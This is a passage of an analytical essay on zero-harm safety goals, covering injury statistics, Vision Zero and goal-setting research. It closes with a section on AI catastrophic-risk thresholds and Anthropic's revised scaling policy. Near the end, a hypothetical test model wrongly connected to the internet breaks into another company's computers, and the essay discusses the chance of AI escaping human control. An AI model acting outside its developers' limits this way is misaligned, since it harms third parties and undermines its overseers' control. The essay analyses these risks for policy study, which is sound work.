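The recordable rate is also a poor measure of everyday safety at most firms. Hallowell and colleagues collected monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction organisations over 15 years. They fitted several statistical models to each organisation's record, chose the best one and tested how well it predicted injury rates that had not been used to fit it. The models succeeded in only 2 to 4% of trials, so the researchers call the rate 96 to 98% random. Past rates were reasonably useful for prediction only with at least 100 months of data.

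The study gives its sample as 3.26 trillion hours of work, and the version that Hallowell and colleagues published in a safety journal in 2021 repeats the figure. It must be a mistake, because it would mean the ten organisations had about 109 million full-time workers. If the true figure is 3.26 billion hours, they had about 109,000, which is plausible.

The argument about chance doesn't depend on the sample. If a firm records N injuries, the 95% margin of error on its rate is roughly 1.96/√N of the rate itself. To know that a rate is 1.0 to within 0.05, the firm needs

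1.96/√N = 0.05, so N = (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 1,537 injuries

At one injury per 200,000 hours, that takes about 307 million hours, or a year's work by 154,000 people. The researchers illustrate the problem with three invented companies.

| | Injuries | Hours worked | Reported rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 35 to 1,128 |
| Company B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
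| Company C | 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

A client choosing between B and C would probably think C was much safer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A manager at B could also earn or lose a bonus without having changed anything.

"Random" here describes short-term ups and downs. Firms can still differ in safety, prevention can still make a difference, and a rate averaged over a large company and many years is still informative. The finding that the rate has no association with deaths needs more caution. If the sample was 3.26 billion hours and the workers died at about the usual American construction rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, there were about 160 deaths spread over 1,800 monthly records, so a moderate association could be hard to detect. The study is still evidence against using the recordable rate as a stand-in for the risk of death.

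### Targets and unreported injuries

Many injuries never reach the records. Rosenman and colleagues (2006) compared several sources of data on work injuries and illnesses in Michigan and estimated that the official national survey missed 61 to 68% of them. Some of the gap comes from workers and conditions that the survey doesn't cover well, rather than from concealment by employers.

Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) studied 38 construction contractors on one large American site where a shared insurance programme kept its own medical records. They compared these records with the injury logs that the contractors kept for OSHA. Contractors whose workers rated their safety climate as poor had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% for those with a good safety climate. If two such firms each had 100 recordable injuries, the one with the poor climate would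 report 19 and the other 53, so the firm with the poor climate would look safer by its official rate.

Bonuses tied to low injury rates give people a reason not to report injuries, and Texas City's 2005 plan listed fear of consequences as a reason staff did not report every incident. There is little direct evidence about the effect of bonuses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, found in 2012 that about a quarter of American manufacturers had safety incentive programmes. It identified only two studies of how such programmes affect reporting, and neither showed an effect. The experts it interviewed still thought that rewards for low rates could discourage reporting.

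The GAO's earlier review, from 2009, found more direct pressure. Over a third of the workplace doctors and nurses it surveyed said that someone had pressed them to undertreat injured workers to hide or play down an injury. Using a bandage instead of stitches, for example, can keep an injury off the log. In 2010 David Michaels, then head of OSHA, told safety professionals that he "frankly doesn't believe" the national injury rates and blamed incentive programmes, according to ISHN. He also pointed out that BP's fatality rate was still zero the day after the Texas City explosion, because all the dead were contractors.

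A 2016 OSHA rule prohibits employers from punishing workers for reporting injuries and from using procedures that would deter a reasonable employee from reporting them. OSHA at first suggested that withholding a prize after someone reported an injury could break the rule. In 2018 it said employers may reward low injury rates if they also take steps to make workers feel free to report, such as rewarding people who point out hazards. American companies can therefore still pay bonuses like those at Texas City.

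### Reason's paradox and the safety plateau

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents, warned about zero goals in *Safety paradoxes and safety culture* (2000). Organisations usually measure safety by counting failures, so the fewer accidents they have, the less they learn about how safe they are. Reason argued that an unquestioning belief in absolute safety can get in the way of achievable goals, while a preoccupation with failure can make an organisation highly reliable. He compared safety to a long guerrilla war without a final victory. Managers who believe they have almost eliminated accidents may stop looking for hazards.

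Examples of such reliability usually include nuclear power stations, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They are weak evidence of what causes it, because researchers chose them for their good records and they have more money and stricter training than most workplaces. Reason's objection applies only to an unquestioning belief in zero. Someone who holds the zero accident vision and treats every near miss as a warning is doing what Reason recommended.

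*Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2016) reviews research on why injury rates stop falling and why large accidents still surprise companies with good figures. Dekker and Pitzer suggest that common safety methods are partly responsible. In their account, a record close to zero makes managers feel invulnerable, and money goes to unproductive programmes. Companies keep rules that restrict workers after those rules have stopped being useful, and people who are accountable for injury figures suppress bad news. According to Harvey, Waterson and Dainty's summary in *Beyond ConCA*, these methods draw attention to trivial risks and leave organisations open to rare catastrophes.

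Texas City fits much of this account. In 2004 its behaviour programme recorded 48,000 observations of workers but seldom covered process hazards. Workers there thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe. But one disaster can't show how common the pattern is, and a plateau in injuries has a simpler possible explanation. If injuries keep falling by 5% a year, a company with 100 injuries has five fewer the next year, while one with ten has only half an injury fewer on average. Progress then seems to have stopped even though the methods work as well as before.

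### Counting leaks and controls instead

After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for industry-wide measures of process safety. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published a standard in 2010 with four levels of measures. The top two count leaks and other releases by size. The third counts events that challenge a safety system, such as a pressure relief valve opening, and the fourth tracks routine work such as inspections done on time. Norway's offshore regulator has combined data on leaks, well kicks and tests of safety equipment in an annual survey since about 2000. For drilling, the Chemical Safety Board suggests measures such as how quickly crews respond to kicks and how many critical tasks lack an up-to-date procedure.

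In *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (2023), Oguz Erkal and Hallowell propose inspecting construction hazards that have enough energy to kill, such as work at height or under a suspended load. The score is the share of these hazards with a control that still protects people when someone makes a mistake. This is close to Vision Zero's reasoning about crash energy. The inspections also give a firm far more data than injuries do. If a site inspects 400 such hazards and finds 80% of them controlled, the score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, while the site's recordable injury rate for the same month may be based on a single injury.

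It is much less certain that these measures predict serious accidents. Harvey and colleagues cite studies in which accidents did not match inspection results or supposed leading indicators. Testing a measure against disasters would take decades. If an industry has one disaster a year, and plants in the worse-scoring half are twice as likely to have one, researchers would need about 70 disasters, and so about 70 years, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Leaks happen often enough to count and come before many fires and explosions, so researchers can test sooner whether poor inspection scores predict leaks.

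Companies can also manipulate the new measures. If a refinery pays managers for closing safety actions, some of them will mark actions as closed when the work hasn't been done. Before the explosion at Texas City, staff had ticked off steps in the start-up procedure that nobody had carried out. Leak counts are harder to falsify in this way, but they still depend on someone reporting the leaks.

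## When an unreachable goal is rational

Better measurement does not answer a more basic objection to zero goals, that it seems irrational to aim for something nobody expects to achieve. Philosophers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reply that such a goal can be rational if setting it brings people closer to it.

### Goals that further their own achievement

Decision theorists usually take goals as given and look for the best means of achieving them. Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, asked instead what properties a goal needs if people set it in order to achieve it. They call a goal with these properties "achievement-inducing". Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, borrows their theory for a dispute about whether truth is the goal of inquiry. In Olsson's first version, a goal G is achievement-inducing for someone if

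P(they achieve G | they set G) > P(they achieve G)

Every unreachable goal fails this test, because both probabilities are zero. Olsson therefore revises the test so that a goal also passes if setting it makes people more likely to partly achieve it or get closer to it.

The inequality has to describe cause and effect, so the test should be whether the same company would have done worse without the goal. Olsson adds that passing the test is not enough to make a goal worth having, since the goal of raising one's hand passes easily. The test helps people choose between goals that are already attractive, such as ending road deaths or halving them.

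Edvardsson and Hansson list four properties that make a goal achievement-inducing: it is precise, people can check their progress towards it, they can get closer to it, and it motivates them. Precision has three parts: people know which way to go (directional precision), how far (completive precision) and by when (temporal precision).

| Goal | Direction | How far | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people should die on the roads | Yes | No | No |
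| Nobody should die on the roads | Yes | Yes | No |
| No more than 133 people should die on the roads in 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To check progress toward a goal, people must be able to tell whether they have reached it and, if not, how far they still have to go. A goal of cutting a pollutant to a level that no instrument can detect would fail this test. Approachability depends on how close people can get to the goal, how certain they are of getting that close, and what it costs. A goal can be approachable even if people can't fully reach it.

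These properties can conflict. In one of Edvardsson and Hansson's examples, a team can aim to win 12 of its 20 games by at least two goals, with further conditions for the other eight, or to beat all its opponents easily. The detailed goal is easier to plan by, but the boastful one probably makes the players try harder. Edvardsson and Hansson propose combining a visionary goal, which motivates people, with precise interim targets, which guide them.

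Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, requires interim targets to add useful information, be consistent with one another, cover the main parts of the larger goal without overlapping, and contribute to achieving it. In one example, a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes sets a target of solving a higher percentage of sex crimes, then removes any case still unsolved after three weeks. The percentage may rise without the police solving any more crimes. Texas City's recordable injury rate had the same defect, since it was precise and easy to check but largely irrelevant to preventing explosions.

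### How Vision Zero scores

In *Rational policy goals*, Rosencrantz (2006) applied the four criteria to Vision Zero. The goal makes clear which way to go and how far, but sets no deadline. Rosencrantz warned that the government could replace each missed interim target with an easier one without contradicting the goal, and so gradually become less ambitious.

This has not really happened. The 2007 target required deaths to fall by 6.1% a year from 1996, the 2020 target required 5.2% a year from 2007, and the 2030 target requires 5.6% a year from 2018. Sweden has kept the required pace roughly the same but has rarely achieved it.

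Progress is measurable, but the goal covers both deaths and serious injuries without any rule for comparing them. Rosencrantz noted that deaths had fallen since 1997 while serious injuries had not. Sweden had 18 fewer deaths in 2025 than in 2019, but hospitals reported 1,577 more serious injuries. Sweden therefore came closer to its goal only if one death counts for more than about 88 serious injuries, or if most of the increase comes from better reporting.

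Rosencrantz found approachability the least problematic of the criteria. Morgan, a critic of the policy in the Australian state of Victoria, estimated in 2018 that 25 to 30% of fatal and serious crashes would probably always remain, even with widespread automatic braking and lower urban speed limits. Morgan cited no published details of the case studies behind this figure. Even if it is right, Victoria could still prevent 70 to 75% of these crashes and so move much closer to zero.

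Rosencrantz concluded that the goal is rational because it satisfies all four criteria at least minimally, but left open whether it motivates anyone. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) also found that the goal is not irrational in *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?*. They describe the criteria as independently developed, although two of the three authors had developed them.

The fact that people can get closer to a goal, even if they never reach it, is only a weak reason to adopt it, because the same is true of almost any worthwhile goal. It can't show that Sweden should aim for zero road deaths instead of 100, which is equally approachable and easier to reach. The case for zero therefore rests mainly on motivation, or on the ethical view that no other number is acceptable.

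### The case for attainable goals

Managers often learn to set SMART goals, which are specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and time-bound. The attainability rule has a practical purpose, since people who realise they can't reach a goal may stop trying. In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) considers this objection and three others: that utopian goals are too imprecise to guide action, too far-reaching to guide it, and morally objectionable. She defends such goals only tentatively.

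Robert Long, one of Dekker's co-authors on the salvation narrative, made the motivational objection in 2012 about zero harm in mining and construction. He argued that absolute goals break the first rule of goal-setting, achievability, and that talk of zero harm "primes workers for failure". In his account, workers know that people make mistakes, so they expect the goal to fail, become frustrated and cynical, and then put in less effort. Long also objects that zero harm is an "avoidance goal", met by the absence of something, and would like managers to talk about keeping people safe instead.

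A company can easily answer the complaint about avoidance by renaming its goal "everyone goes home safe" and changing nothing else. The argument about failure is more serious, especially for annual targets. A building site that averages four injuries a year has an even chance of missing an annual target of zero within nine weeks, whereas a goal without a deadline can't fail in this way.

Rosencrantz also points out that people pursue liberty and justice without expecting to achieve them fully. This shows that an unreachable goal can motivate people, but the comparison is imperfect because few people who fight for justice have to report monthly progress to a manager, as people working toward a zero-harm target may have to.

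Roos and Nyberg (2005) interviewed 20 Swedish local politicians responsible for road safety, and most considered Vision Zero important but unrealistic. A few thought a vision that nobody could achieve was meaningless, while others thought Vision Zero was still the only morally acceptable goal. The interviews can't show which politicians did more for safety.

### Experiments on difficult goals

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed the theory that both sides cite. Their 2002 review summarises meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Difficult goals improved performance by 0.52 to 0.82 standard deviations compared with easier ones, and specific, difficult goals improved it by 0.42 to 0.80 compared with telling people to do their best. An improvement of 0.52 means that the average person with a difficult goal does better than about 70% of people with easier goals.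 Mento, Steel and Karren (1987), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, likewise found strong support for the benefits of difficult goals in research from 1966 to 1984. Most of that research was published, and journals prefer positive results, so the true effects may be somewhat smaller.

Locke and Latham found that performance stops improving when people reach the limit of their ability or lose their commitment to the goal. This partly supports Long, but it implies that the danger depends on commitment rather than on whether the goal is reachable. Donovan and Radosevich (1998) found in a meta-analysis that the combined effect of goal difficulty and commitment explained less than 3% of the differences in performance. But few studies had tested this effect, and nearly everyone in a short laboratory task may accept their goal, which would leave little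 variation in commitment to study.

People may also dismiss an impossible goal before they have made any plans. *I think I can, I think I can* describes two experiments in which 42 and 151 people searched for words in puzzles. They quickly accepted very easy goals and quickly rejected impossible ones, but spent longer thinking about goals in between. The extra time affected their strategies, which in turn affected their results. If road planners behave in the same way, they will think more about an interim target that looks just about possible than about a target of zero.

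*Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports two newer experiments that tested very ambitious goals on a harder task. Participants ran a simulated airline through three ten-year rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant or team either a moderate profit goal, which half of the people in pilot tests had reached, or a "stretch" goal, which only a tenth had reached. The first experiment used 39 teams of managers, and the second used 59 students working alone. The table shows profits in the third round.

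| Profit in millions of dollars | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, moderate goal | 112 | 120 | 113 |
| Managers, stretch goal | 6 | 144 | 219 |
| Students, moderate goal | 138 | 149 | 115 |
| Students, stretch goal | 185 | 362 | 527 |

Only 19% of the managers' teams and 13% of the students reached their stretch goals. Results varied far more under stretch goals than under moderate ones, but Gary and colleagues found no significant difference in the median or mean.

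The students with stretch goals earned more than twice as much on average as the others, but this finding is less certain than the one about the median. Gary and colleagues compared means on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few very large profits. On the ordinary scale, by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 25. A government that adds up the lives saved in 100 cities should care about the mean, because a few great successes can make up for many cities that gain nothing. The owner of a single chemical plant has more reason to fear the wider spread of outcomes.

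The students' commitment fell as Long would predict. Both groups began at a similar level, 5.4 out of 10 for stretch goals and 5.8 for moderate ones. By the third round, commitment had dropped to 4.0 in the stretch group and risen to 6.1 in the other. Gary and colleagues estimated what the students were really aiming for with a formula in which C is commitment on a scale from 0 to 1:

real aim = C × assigned goal + (1 − C) × past result

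On this estimate, students with stretch goals were aiming for $438 million, which was 47% below their assigned goal, compared with $117 million in the moderate group. So an ambitious goal might raise people's aims even after they have stopped believing in it. However, this result is partly built into the formula, because the assigned goal is one of its terms.

The students also had a target for each year from the third onwards, so interim targets did not keep them committed, though those targets may also have been too hard. The students earned a bonus for every target they met, and those with stretch goals may have lost interest partly because they kept missing out on bonuses. Sweden has no deadline for reaching zero and no bonuses for doing so, and its public sector often treats a missed goal as a reason to provide more funds.

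Stretch goals made participants more willing to take risks, and participants more often changed their prices, hiring and other decisions by more than 30% at a time. Advocates of stretch goals want such bold experiments, and the first 2+1 road was one, but the same boldness could be dangerous at a refinery.

In *The paradox of stretch goals*, Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011) argue on theoretical grounds that seemingly impossible goals appeal most to the organisations least able to bear the risks. In their view, an organisation benefits from such a goal only if it has done well recently and has resources to spare. Sweden in 1997 and Alcoa in 1987 were already safer than most, which fits the theory. But they might also have done well with a modest goal.

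Latham and colleagues found another exception to the benefits of difficult targets. When people don't yet know how to do a task, a difficult numerical target can distract them from learning how, and a specific learning goal works better. O'Neill's rule that plant managers explain each injury within 24 hours was close to a learning goal, because it required them to identify causes and remedies, not to reach a lower injury rate.

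Ordóñez and colleagues warned in 2009 that specific goals can narrow people's attention and encourage cheating. In a proofreading experiment they cite, students told to do their best were more likely to correct both grammar and content than students told to correct only one of them. In another, people made words from sets of letters and checked their own answers. Those who missed a set goal were more likely to overstate their scores than those told only to do their best, even when no money was at stake. Cheating was most common among those who narrowly missed the goal, much like a site manager with a zero-injury target who has a single injury in December. Locke and Latham replied that Ordóñez and colleagues relied too much on anecdotes, but the word experiment is direct evidence that goals can encourage cheating.

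Studies of real road targets are less rigorous. In 1993 Elvik compared how accident rates changed in Norwegian counties during the 1980s. Counties with numerical targets improved more than those with targets stated only in words, and counties with highly ambitious numerical targets improved the most. The counties had chosen their own targets, so those that cared most about safety may have chosen the hardest ones. Wong and colleagues (2006) found that road deaths fell overall in 14 countries after they adopted numerical targets. Both studies are better evidence for interim targets than for a target of zero.

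### The cases compared

Belin and Tillgren's history of the failed law on system designers suggests that goals also need to be precise about who must act. Vision Zero gives the main role to system designers, and in workplace safety Zwetsloot and Kines give it to companies and other organisations. This leads to the hypothesis that a zero goal works when it comes with interim targets and is addressed to people who control the system, and fails when it is addressed to people who don't.

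| Case | Who had to act | Did they control the outcome? | Dated steps | Was progress measurable? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Road authorities, carmakers | Largely | Yes | Deaths yes, serious injuries poorly | Deaths down about 60% |
| New York | City departments, police | Partly | Final date | Yes | Deaths down about 25% |
| San Francisco | City departments | Partly | Final date | Only over many years | No change in deaths |
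| Los Angeles | City departments | Partly | Yes | Yes | Deaths rose |
| Hoboken | City government | Largely | Final date | Only over many years | Nine years without a death |
| Zero Defects | Mostly workers | Little | Yes | Yes | Large early gains, then decline |
| Alcoa | Plant managers | Yes | None prominent | Injuries yes, deaths poorly | Lost-workday rate down about 90%, deaths continued |
| British contractors | Contractors, subcontractors | Partly | Unclear | Only across many sites | No clear benefit |
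| DuPont, La Porte | Managers and workers | Managers yes, workers little | Yearly bonuses | Injuries yes, process safety poorly | Four deaths in 2014 |
| BP, Texas City | Managers and workers | Managers yes, workers little | Yearly bonuses | Injuries yes, process safety partly | 15 deaths in 2005 |

Sweden and Alcoa fit the first half of the hypothesis best, though neither fits perfectly. Sweden missed its interim targets for 2000 and 2007 by wide margins, and Great Britain reduced its death rate almost as much without a zero goal. Alcoa cut injuries without prominent interim targets. Hoboken's run without a traffic death began before the city adopted a zero goal.

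Los Angeles is a clearer exception. The city could rebuild its own streets and had money and an interim target, but deaths rose. At Texas City and La Porte, managers had the power to replace the dangerous equipment and had yearly targets to meet. Those targets measured the wrong harm, so they failed Edvardsson Björnberg's requirement that an interim target contribute to the larger goal. San Francisco is harder to explain, though its lack of speed cameras limited its control.

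The evidence supports the second half of the hypothesis better than the first, though few cases test it. The most lasting gains from Zero Defects did not come from workers' pledges, and at Tata Steel the zero vision came with calls to punish workers. The early falls in defects are the main evidence against it.

The hypothesis fits more cases if it also requires the people in charge to act on the hazards they find and the interim targets to measure the harm that matters. But it then has four yes-or-no conditions, which allow 16 combinations, and the table has only ten cases. Someone who already knows the results could make almost any pattern fit. Whether a city "controlled" its streets is also a judgement, and knowing how many people died there can easily influence it.

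An experiment would be more convincing. Large contractors could randomly assign each of their regional divisions either interim targets alone or the same targets plus a zero goal. The trial would need about 640 serious injuries in total to have a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction. The twenty largest British contractors recorded about 350 in four years, so all of them would have to take part for more than seven years. Inspections of the deadliest hazards could give a quicker but less direct answer.

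## Zero catastrophic risk as an aim in AI development

Some researchers, campaigners and companies want to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe close to zero. A catastrophe here means that AI systems cause or enable harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Road authorities try to reduce the number of deaths to zero, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so the target in AI applies to a probability rather than a count. People disagree about how low that probability must be before a company may build or release a more capable system, and about who should decide.

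### Bans, numerical limits and company rules

The strictest widely supported demand is for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for the ban in October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have signed its statement. The ban would last until most scientists agree that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports doing so. If everyone obeyed, the risk from superintelligence would be close to zero for as long as the ban lasted. But scientists can agree that something is safe without thinking the risk is zero. Zvi Mowshowitz explains why he signed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and asks for a risk that is "not zero, but far lower than it is now".

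Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, proposes in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that an acceptable chance of extinction would be one in 100 million to one in a billion. He reasons that it must be lower than the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, which he takes to be one in ten million a year. Shortform (2025), summarising an interview, also gives one in 100 million as a yearly limit. Russell considers current AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a chance of extinction of roughly one in a thousand a year.

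Some heads of AI companies have given higher figures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, and Sundar Pichai of Google put it at 10%. A 25% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 1.4% a year, more than a million times Russell's higher limit.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three students, calls this probability the "Compton constant". In a story the paper describes as apocryphal, the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 33,000. But the figure is uncertain, and News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives Compton's odds as slightly less than one in three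 million, about 90 times smaller.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that AI companies and regulators adopt written limits on risk, as other industries have. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. It also lets a company compare different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in the same units. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A test can show fairly well whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, but not how likely someone is to use them.

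The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to specify how much risk they will accept. They must use this limit to decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model, according to the commitment quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies set the limit themselves but must do so in advance. The code can therefore stop a company from relaxing its standard just before a release, but it does not set the same standard for every company.

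None of these proposals demands zero risk. In a statement to the US Senate, Russell said that researchers don't know how to ensure "with absolute certainty" that AI as capable as humans would stay safe, but his numerical limits don't require certainty. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

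Nobody seems to have worked out what Vision Zero would mean for AI. Proposals for numerical limits on risk draw on nuclear power and aviation. The closest match to Vision Zero is Stuart Russell's demand that developers prove to regulators that their systems are safe, because both place responsibility on designers.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the first company framework for catastrophic risk in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

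The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer includes that commitment. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the most capable models, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Both conditions are hard to meet when several companies are at a similar stage and keep their work secret. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is right.

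The company mainly argues that risk depends on every developer. If a careful one stops and the others continue, the least careful set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had acted slowly, that one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures alone, and that the thresholds were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

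Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They still think that it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A real pause could also have persuaded governments that the danger was serious. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not have kept.

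Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical. The previous version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. The new version lets Anthropic cross a threshold first. Mowshowitz also argues that employees had presented the old commitment as binding and that people relied on it. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, considers the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon it but that it should still answer for breaking a promise.

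Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now regard all AI companies' safety commitments as worthless, and he expects the change to leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He also quotes Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who replies that the company had expected better conditions for policy and coordination, and that its new promises of openness still matter to some degree.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but achievable, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Setting achievable goals follows the attainability rule from the debate about utopian goals. Rosencrantz's warning about Vision Zero also applies here, since a company can replace each missed goal with an easier one. Anthropic says it will try not to do this merely because it missed a goal. It also promises to keep its old roadmaps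 online, so outsiders can check whether its goals have become easier.

### Designers with competitors

The Swedish road authority has no competitors, so if it closes a dangerous road, nobody opens another one beside it. An AI company controls only its own models. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. NDTV reports that one of them told Russell privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which would make governments regulate.

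Simple arithmetic shows what the argument from competition requires. Suppose five developers each add an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year.

all five continue: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

one stops: 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

Stopping alone therefore helps unless it makes the others more dangerous. The total returns to 4.9% if the risk from each of the other four rises by a quarter, to 1.25%. If the developer that stops was five times safer than the rest, with a risk of 0.2%, a rise of only about 5% in the others' risk, to 1.05% each, would cancel the benefit.

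The safer a company is compared with its rivals, the weaker the case for it to stop alone. But a company can easily persuade itself that it is safer than they are. Mowshowitz fears that companies will use worse competitors as an excuse to go ahead at almost any level of risk. Anthropic's argument is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured how rivals would respond to a pause.

AI developers are more like carmakers than road authorities, because carmakers also compete. Crash-test ratings rewarded the safer carmakers, and regulation set a minimum standard for all of them. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival has if it could do so at similar cost, which might have a similar effect. It also says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge every leading developer's safety case. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic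 and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down by itself without regulators. Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic believes this, it should campaign harder for strong rules than it does.

### Three million clean years

Sweden can see every year whether it is getting closer to zero road deaths. An AI catastrophe may happen only once, so the years before it offer little evidence of how close the risk is to zero. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million a year takes three million years without a catastrophe. The table applies the rule to Russell's proposal and to limits that Koessler and colleagues cite.

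| Limit | Highest accepted chance | Clean record needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation: a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 3 billion flight-hours |
| UK nuclear: death of a member of the public, "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 30,000 plant-years |
| UK nuclear: the same, "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in a million per plant-year | 3 million plant-years |
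| Russell: human extinction caused by AI | 1 in 100 million per year | 300 million years |

Airlines can measure risk by adding up the hours of thousands of aircraft, but this method can't be used for humanity because there is only one. Engineers can also approve a design before it has run for billions of hours, by measuring how often the parts fail and calculating how often the whole system will fail. If two independent systems each fail about once in 31,600 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation is accurate only if the measured failure rates are accurate and the systems fail independently.

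Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar approach for biological weapons, with separate assessors for each of five steps from the first idea to the release. If each step has a 10% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the true figure is 20% at each step, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,100, 32 times higher. Moderate errors at each step can therefore produce a very large error in the result. The errors may also all go in the same direction, because one capable model could help with every step.

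Risks also add up over time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% chance of extinction would not be reason enough to halt AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carries a 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk to 2% over 35 releases, the risk from each could be no more than about one in 1,700.

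Developers still need interim targets, and so far their targets mostly measure their own activities. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had achieved two roadmap goals: launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on improving its safeguards. Both are easy to verify, but they track work done, much like a road authority's count of the barrier projects it has started. Anthropic seems to have recognized this problem with the research projects, because it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

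### Counting and reporting smaller incidents

Smaller incidents happen often enough for companies to count, but the count may not reflect the risk of catastrophe. BP had low injury rates before both of its major accidents. Bellamy's Dutch study suggests looking for minor incidents that involve the same hazard as the feared disaster. By that reasoning, a model entering a computer system without permission is a better indicator of catastrophic risk than a chatbot's factual mistakes, just as a gas leak at a refinery is a better indicator than cut fingers.

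Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills and tells the model it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The model then breaks into another company's computers. The damage may be small, but the incident involves the same hazard as a loss of control, because the model has acted outside the limits its developers meant to set.

Koessler and colleagues recommend gathering data on near misses and small-scale harm, because past incidents provide little evidence for estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

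Such a case would reveal a hazard that the company could fix, but the number of such cases would be a poor measure of its safety. Nobody could calculate a rate without knowing how many tests each company ran, and a company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't. If one company published four cases and a rival published none, the first company's models might be more dangerous, or that company might have searched more thoroughly.

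The count also depends on what companies choose to disclose. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal. A company that made the same mistakes but published no such list would look better.

A company that disclosed a break-in by one of its models could expect questions from regulators. Companies may stay silent to avoid such an inquiry, even though it is not a punishment. Workers at La Porte had a similar incentive not to report injuries, because each report reduced the bonuses of a worker's whole group. Outsiders cannot see suppressed reports, so a lack of published incidents does not show that a company had none.

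O'Neill's practice at Alcoa suggests a better rule. He expected managers to report injuries within a day and dismissed one who had concealed how serious an incident was. Regulators could likewise treat prompt disclosure leniently and punish delay or concealment. Speed matters because other companies may be making the same mistake in their own tests.

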